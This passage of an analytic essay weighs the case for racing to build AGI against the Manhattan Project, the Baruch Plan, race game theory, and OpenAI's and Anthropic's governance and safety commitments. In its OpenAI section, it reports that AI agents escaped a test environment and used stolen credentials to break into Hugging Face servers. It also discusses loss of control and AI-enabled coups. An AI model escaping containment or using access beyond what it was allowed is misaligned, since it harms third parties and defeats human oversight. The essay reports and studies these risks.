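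Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project because he thought the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to be able to retaliate, and he never meant the Allies to use theirs, according to a passage quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear by the end of that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

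*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat wrote in 1985, explains why he thought the other scientists stayed. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose any further use once peace came. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years. He also wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

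Einstein regretted his part and said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he would "have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. A few physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to work on the bomb from the beginning, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*.

### Who decided to use it

The scientists had little control over the bomb even before it existed. The army took over the project in 1942 and kept each part of it secret from the others. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that he mainly came across as a possible security risk.

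In the spring of 1945 Stimson formed a committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on the bomb. On 1 June it recommended using the weapon on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists from the Chicago laboratory, among them Szilard, signed the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck, who led the group. They argued that America could not keep its lead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal to control atomic weapons. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

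Stimson's committee consulted four senior scientists, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. They replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The scientists who built the bomb were divided, and the ones the government consulted agreed with the government. Szilard then collected about seventy signatures on a petition to Truman, who probably never saw it.

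The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Truman and Stimson argued that the attacks avoided an invasion that would have killed more people. Historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the bombings, particularly after the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August. Nobody could have predicted from Szilard and Rotblat's good intentions how Truman would use the bomb. They had supported the project as a deterrent against a nuclear-armed Germany, and it led to a first strike on a country with no nuclear weapons.

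After the war the scientists campaigned to take atomic energy away from the army, and in August 1946 Congress gave it to a civilian commission, which left the bomb with the same government. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who thinks the campaign took effort that the scientists might have spent examining plans for international control. Oppenheimer told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy.

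### The Baruch Plan

The United States then considered giving up its monopoly. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a state from turning a civilian nuclear programme into a military one, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be in many countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

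Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, mainly because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. Under his version, no state could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the Americans destroying their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators.

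Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, observed that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a Soviet veto.

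The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for Congress, describes the plan as a serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical. They find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for the talks and was continuing them for propaganda, as the Soviets were. They doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as an intolerable danger. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and because they expected their monopoly to last.

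Groves was especially confident, comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped, and so had an official American history of the project, which Groves had supported publishing. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies.

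The United States had gained less from its monopoly than it hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe report that James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, turned to international control in late 1945 because he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 bombs. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 in the world, many of them hydrogen bombs.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

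Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

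The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. It recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967, and commits them to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they may have civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

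It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed. Many states that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection and would have risked losing it by building one. Enriching uranium or making plutonium was also expensive and hard to hide. Still, the record shows that some states able to build a decisive weapon will choose not to. Measures far weaker than Baruch's world authority have held the number of nuclear states to nine. The treaty did not stop the existing powers from building tens of thousands more weapons, and it came 25 years after Hiroshima, when five states already had the bomb.

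### How far the comparison with AGI holds

The scientists of 1942 thought that *r0* in the earlier inequality, the chance that the rival would get the weapon first if they abstained, was high, when it was very low. Their mistake doesn't make the decision to start unreasonable, since they had to act on what they knew and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the low value of *r0* does count against continuing for the same reason after 1944. A decision that depends so heavily on one estimate needs reviewing whenever the estimate changes, and Rotblat was nearly alone in reviewing this one.

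A supporter of building first might reply that Stalin, not Hitler, was the rival to consider. He also wanted the bomb, and might have had it alone if the Americans had not built it. This is a better argument than the one about Hitler, although few of the scientists made it at the time. But the Soviet effort was partly a response to the American one. Stalin's physicists relied on stolen American designs, and he greatly accelerated their work after Hiroshima. Without the Manhattan Project, a Soviet bomb would probably have come later, though nobody knows how much later. Britain, which had begun a concerted programme before anyone else, might have finished first.

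The success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only weak evidence that a similar treaty would work for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A stolen model can also be copied at almost no cost, whereas a state with stolen bomb designs still has to produce the fissile material.

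The chemical firm DuPont built the reactors that made the plutonium, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, but it never owned a bomb. AI companies, by contrast, own their models, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that ownership gives them more influence than Szilard had.

For the public, the most important difference between the atomic bomb and AGI is that the bomb is almost useless for ruling a country. A president can't use one to read letters, arrest protesters or replace a civil service, and still needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. This is partly why American democracy survived the country's monopoly on the bomb. An AGI that could do all that work would be far more dangerous in the hands of the government that built it, so the nuclear record makes premise 3 look more plausible than it is.

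### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind such calls for the sake of argument. They argue that a race would be self-defeating if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and if governments are rational and know this.

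The leader in such a race first has to avoid a war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system is ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no need to race it. The leader might hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Protecting the research from spies makes it harder for the rival to keep pace, but also gives it more reason to attack.

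If there is no war, the leader still has to keep control of its AI. Only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. But rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. If the leader does keep control of its AI, the few people in charge of it could stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

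Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Both countries would rather hold back together than race, and each races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, ours first and the rival's second:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| We race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to us and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. We do better by holding back whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification, or each side checking on the other, could be far from perfect and still be enough.

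The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, we would need *p* to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, we would race however much we trusted the rival. That is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are likely to speed up when they think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of hurrying, and that cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks are greater.

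The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who also hope for a halt. The paper models two states that can each pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations in the model. If both states fear loss of control enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. If the two are nearly level and fear losing to each other more than they fear catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both expect it to end badly. The United States and China may be close to this last case, since Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it grows as governments take loss of control more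 seriously.

The claim about war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that still looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The nuclear record fits their doubts. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did and did not attack the Soviet programme, although many Americans wrongly believed they had plenty of time.

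In 1946 neither the American nor the Soviet government behaved as if it were in a trust dilemma. American officials called the bomb the "winning weapon", and many of them preferred having it to any agreement that Stalin might accept. Stalin preferred building his own to letting inspectors in. But neither government had to fear that the bomb would escape its owner's control. The Manhattan Project's physicists had considered one comparable danger, that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton, who had warned urgently about German bombs, said later that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The physicists went ahead after calculating that the atmosphere would not burn, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

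## OpenAI: building it before Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", the proposal that became OpenAI. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

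The rival was DeepMind, the laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that Google bought in 2014. In his email, Altman states premise 1 of the argument for building first but gives no reason to think that Google would misuse AGI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he offered no evidence either. The physicists who feared a German bomb knew much more about their rival's character.

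### The original safeguards

Altman wanted a nonprofit to own the technology, so that it "belongs to the world". In June 2015 he suggested a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. By November the plan also required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

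These rules would have restrained investors and employees but given the public no say. The world's ownership of the technology would have amounted to a promise by five rich men to use it well.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no duty to earn a return. Its other safeguard was openness. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, thought that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep a bad one in check. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. He said an unscrupulous group with more hardware could use the published science to build an unsafe AI, so it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", so less than a month after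 the launch the founders had privately agreed that the openness was temporary.

### Who would control the company

In 2017 the founders realised how much computing power they would need. Sutskever told Musk in June that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later he estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman answered with three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, at a date he marked with question marks.

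They all agreed on a for-profit company but not on who should run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half the shares and control at the start. He expected his control to shrink quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want such control, but they feared he would keep it once the company made real progress. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to fear one under Hassabis and then create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the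 prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018, after suggesting that his car company Tesla absorb OpenAI.

OpenAI (2024) published much of this correspondence to defend itself against Musk, so the selection favours its side. The September email is still unusually good evidence of what the founders believed. They did not think good intentions were enough, even from Musk, whom they admired, and they wanted a structure that would hold if his intentions changed.

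### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

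Few companies have made a promise like this, and it answers a real objection to the argument for building first: if the aim is to have AGI in good hands, it shouldn't matter whose they are. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and it left the details to future agreements. The same document commits the company to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety while trailing others would not be enough.

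OpenAI says the last stage has arrived, but it is still competing with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and also presents itself as cautious. The two companies discussed a merger in November 2023, during a crisis over Altman's leadership, but did not merge.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists newer commitments but omits the Charter's promise to stop competing. In it, Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In November he and Brockman proposed capability limits for every leading developer, whereas the Charter committed only OpenAI to step aside.

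### Money and the nonprofit

The nonprofit had announced commitments of $1 billion, but according to OpenAI (2024) it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It thought that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, so in March 2019 it created a company under its control in which investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, almost a hundred times what the donors had given.

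OpenAI argues in its defence that no charity could have paid for its mission, and the record supports this. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that some people were willing to donate but there was a "very large appetite" to invest. In December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and put its chance of mattering compared with Google at 0%.

But OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to lead. A laboratory that studied the safety of other people's models, or advised governments, could have run on donations, though with less influence. Premises 3 and 4 therefore conflict. To have a chance of building AGI first, OpenAI had to take money from investors who expected a profit, and independence from such investors was part of what was supposed to make it more trustworthy than Google.

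The 2019 structure was meant to keep that freedom. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the cap on returns and the nonprofit's powers to override commercial interests and to cancel what the company owed shareholders if safety required it. On paper, a board with no duty to investors could stop the company at any time.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats.

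In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. Musk's view proved more accurate. The nonprofit's control was legally sound, but it failed the first time the board used it to dismiss the company's leader, because the board could not run OpenAI without its researchers and a large investor was ready to hire them.

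The board may have been wrong about Altman. It gave the public few details, and its critics thought it had nearly destroyed a valuable organisation for no good reason. But a safeguard against a powerful chief executive has to work even when he is popular with his employees.

### The restructuring of 2025

The crisis led OpenAI to change its structure again. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the company into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and to make the nonprofit a separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, points out that this charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Fortune reported that twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit and accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the two completely.

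OpenAI negotiated the version it completed in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Taylor (2025), valued its shares in the company at about $130 billion. OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns. Microsoft holds 27% of the company and keeps access to its technology, including any AGI, through 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

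Some safeguards became stronger. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Public officials obtained these terms and can sue OpenAI if it breaks them, which no outsider could have done under Altman's original plan for a five-member board.

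It is less certain whether anyone will use the new powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's conclusion. The two boards also overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board, which means all the others may sit on both boards and supervise themselves.

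### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" to which he had given $38 million. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and award up to $134 billion to the nonprofit. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

The evidence embarrassed both sides. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the foundation controlled OpenAI in name only, since it had hired its first employees a month before the trial and mostly made grants. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that nobody had shown that Musk attached conditions to his donations, or that OpenAI's leaders had promised to remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury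 in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She added that Musk himself had helped plan a for-profit company, which the 2017 emails support. Altman testified that the founders hadn't thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are".

After two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. Musk vowed to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes trial lawyer Ray Seilie, who notes that the court also left open how freely a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

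Musk was a poor representative of the public. He runs a competitor whose chatbot has also had problems with an owner's influence, and he had once wanted to control OpenAI himself. Proof that he knew about the plans for a for-profit company weakens his complaint as a donor, but it doesn't show whether those plans served the people the charity was supposed to benefit.

### Safety staff and the October dismissals

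OpenAI also relied on its own researchers to keep its models safe. In 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in TNW. OpenAI replied that other teams would continue the work and that it was willing to delay releases to meet its safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By February 2026 OpenAI had closed two more teams with similar purposes. Reorganising a team breaks up a group of people with a shared reason to object, though it doesn't prove that less safety work gets done.

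The most serious dispute followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

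OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details or connect the dismissals with METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

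The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They feared their dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside auditors.

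Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company that wants to protect its models from theft has to enforce rules about confidential information, and people who care about safety can break them. But the study of AI-enabled coups relies on auditors with inside access, who need employees to talk to them frankly. If employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, they will probably say less. It would count in OpenAI's favour if METR kept the same access for its next investigation, or if the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the dismissals and published its findings.

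### Did OpenAI restrain Google or speed everyone up?

Google does not have the most capable AI to itself, so OpenAI achieved the aim in Altman's first email. That may have protected the public from a monopoly, but we don't know that Google would have abused one. OpenAI also had more effect on Google's market share than on any restraint Google may have shown.

There are stronger signs that OpenAI sped up the race. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to the founding team, and OpenAI raised each member's salary by $100,000. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had built conversational models but had not opened one to the general public. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. OpenAI was meant to prevent one company from dominating AI, and its former leaders have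 since started several competitors. These include Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that its staff were "recklessly racing" to be first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He was a critic who had left the company, but its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote in a 2026 memo to staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. According to WIRED's report on the memo, Chen concluded that coordinating safety work was harder than ever.

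OpenAI could reply that releasing models early makes people safer. In *Our principles*, Altman argues that society needs time to encounter, understand and adapt to each level of AI in turn. ChatGPT alerted governments and the public to a technology that Google might otherwise have developed quietly. But without OpenAI, others might have built much the same systems only a little later, because computing was getting cheaper and Google's own researchers had published the design on which today's language models are based.

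Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence of ChatGPT's effect on Google. If Google already intended to release a chatbot in 2023, ChatGPT made little difference. If it cut short its safety reviews or raised its budgets in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's entry had a real downside. The growth of Google's largest training runs before and after 2022 would be weaker evidence, since Google might have scaled up faster because larger models had been found to work better, which OpenAI had done much to demonstrate.

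The date matters because safety research also takes time. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI's entry made such systems arrive even a year or two earlier, it raised the chance of losing control if we race (*a1* in the earlier inequality).

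## Anthropic: keeping a cautious developer at the front

In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mention personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

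Anthropic's aim is more modest than OpenAI's original aim of building AGI before Google. Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive whatever the company does, and thinks the world is safer if developers who take the dangers seriously are among the leaders. It has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a sceptical commenter on the forum Hacker News. A cautious developer among the leaders could do safety research on the most capable models, set an example for its competitors, and have a say when governments write laws.

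If this works, Anthropic's presence makes everyone's AI safer. In the earlier inequality, *a1* (the chance of loss of control if we race) would then be lower than *a0* (the chance if we abstain), and Anthropic might not need to be more trustworthy than its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that *u* and *h* are both 0.3, *r0* is 0.9 and *a0* is 0.10. Abstaining then carries a total risk of 0.343, and joining the race is safer only if *a1* is below about 0.06. Anthropic would therefore have to reduce the chance of losing control by about two fifths, which is a lot to expect from one company's research, example and political influence.

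### Does safety research need the best models?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some methods for making AI safe don't work on small models. Researchers also need to learn how well each method works as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models can provide convincing evidence of it.

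In the same document, Anthropic admits that such research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. At first it tried to limit this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally didn't publish work that made models more capable. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's ranking. Research can justify staying close to the frontier, but leading it requires another reason, such as revenue or influence.

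Outsiders can do some of this research too. METR evaluates frontier models without building any, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, which is close enough for many experiments. But outsiders can study a company's training process and unreleased models only if the company lets them.

After five years of research, Anthropic has not solved the central problem of how to align superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, says the company doesn't yet have a plan to do this and isn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both wrote publicly in September, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Safety research may still need frontier models, but their statements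 suggest that access to such models is far from enough.

*Core views* considered this possibility in its pessimistic scenario, in which nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. Anthropic's role would then be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. If the outlook were only slightly better, it might help to halt AI progress while safety research continued. The company was to act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Hubinger and Marks evidently don't think it has that evidence. Anthropic has sounded the alarm, and its leaders have called for a slowdown, but it is still training more powerful models.

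### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main attempt to set an example was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which required stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of capability. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft, and would pause development if it couldn't.

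The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with this change, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The adoption of similar frameworks by other companies is the best evidence that a cautious leader can influence its competitors.

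On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

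Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Claude models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached these thresholds, but the US government was more interested in competitiveness. Finally, no company can currently reach the fifth and highest security level without a government's help.

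The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, also let Anthropic loosen them if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it let people believe the promise was binding. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to stop. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

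They still count some losses. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal of danger, and a published report that calls the risk unacceptable will attract less attention if the developer releases the model anyway. Protection against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry, which weakens premise 4 because theft could cancel Anthropic's lead. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but it sets the goals itself and mostly judges its own progress. By 8 July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4.

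In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match them, and wait if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where the old commitment would have mattered most.

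Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone. If every leading developer believes this, each one's refusal to stop gives the others a reason to continue. Anthropic's competitors copied its framework and some of its filters, which a company can do without leaving the race. Its example has not led anyone to make a major sacrifice, and Anthropic now says it can't promise to make one. The "race to the top" on safety that it hoped to start therefore seems to work only for measures that require fairly little sacrifice.

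### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share offering

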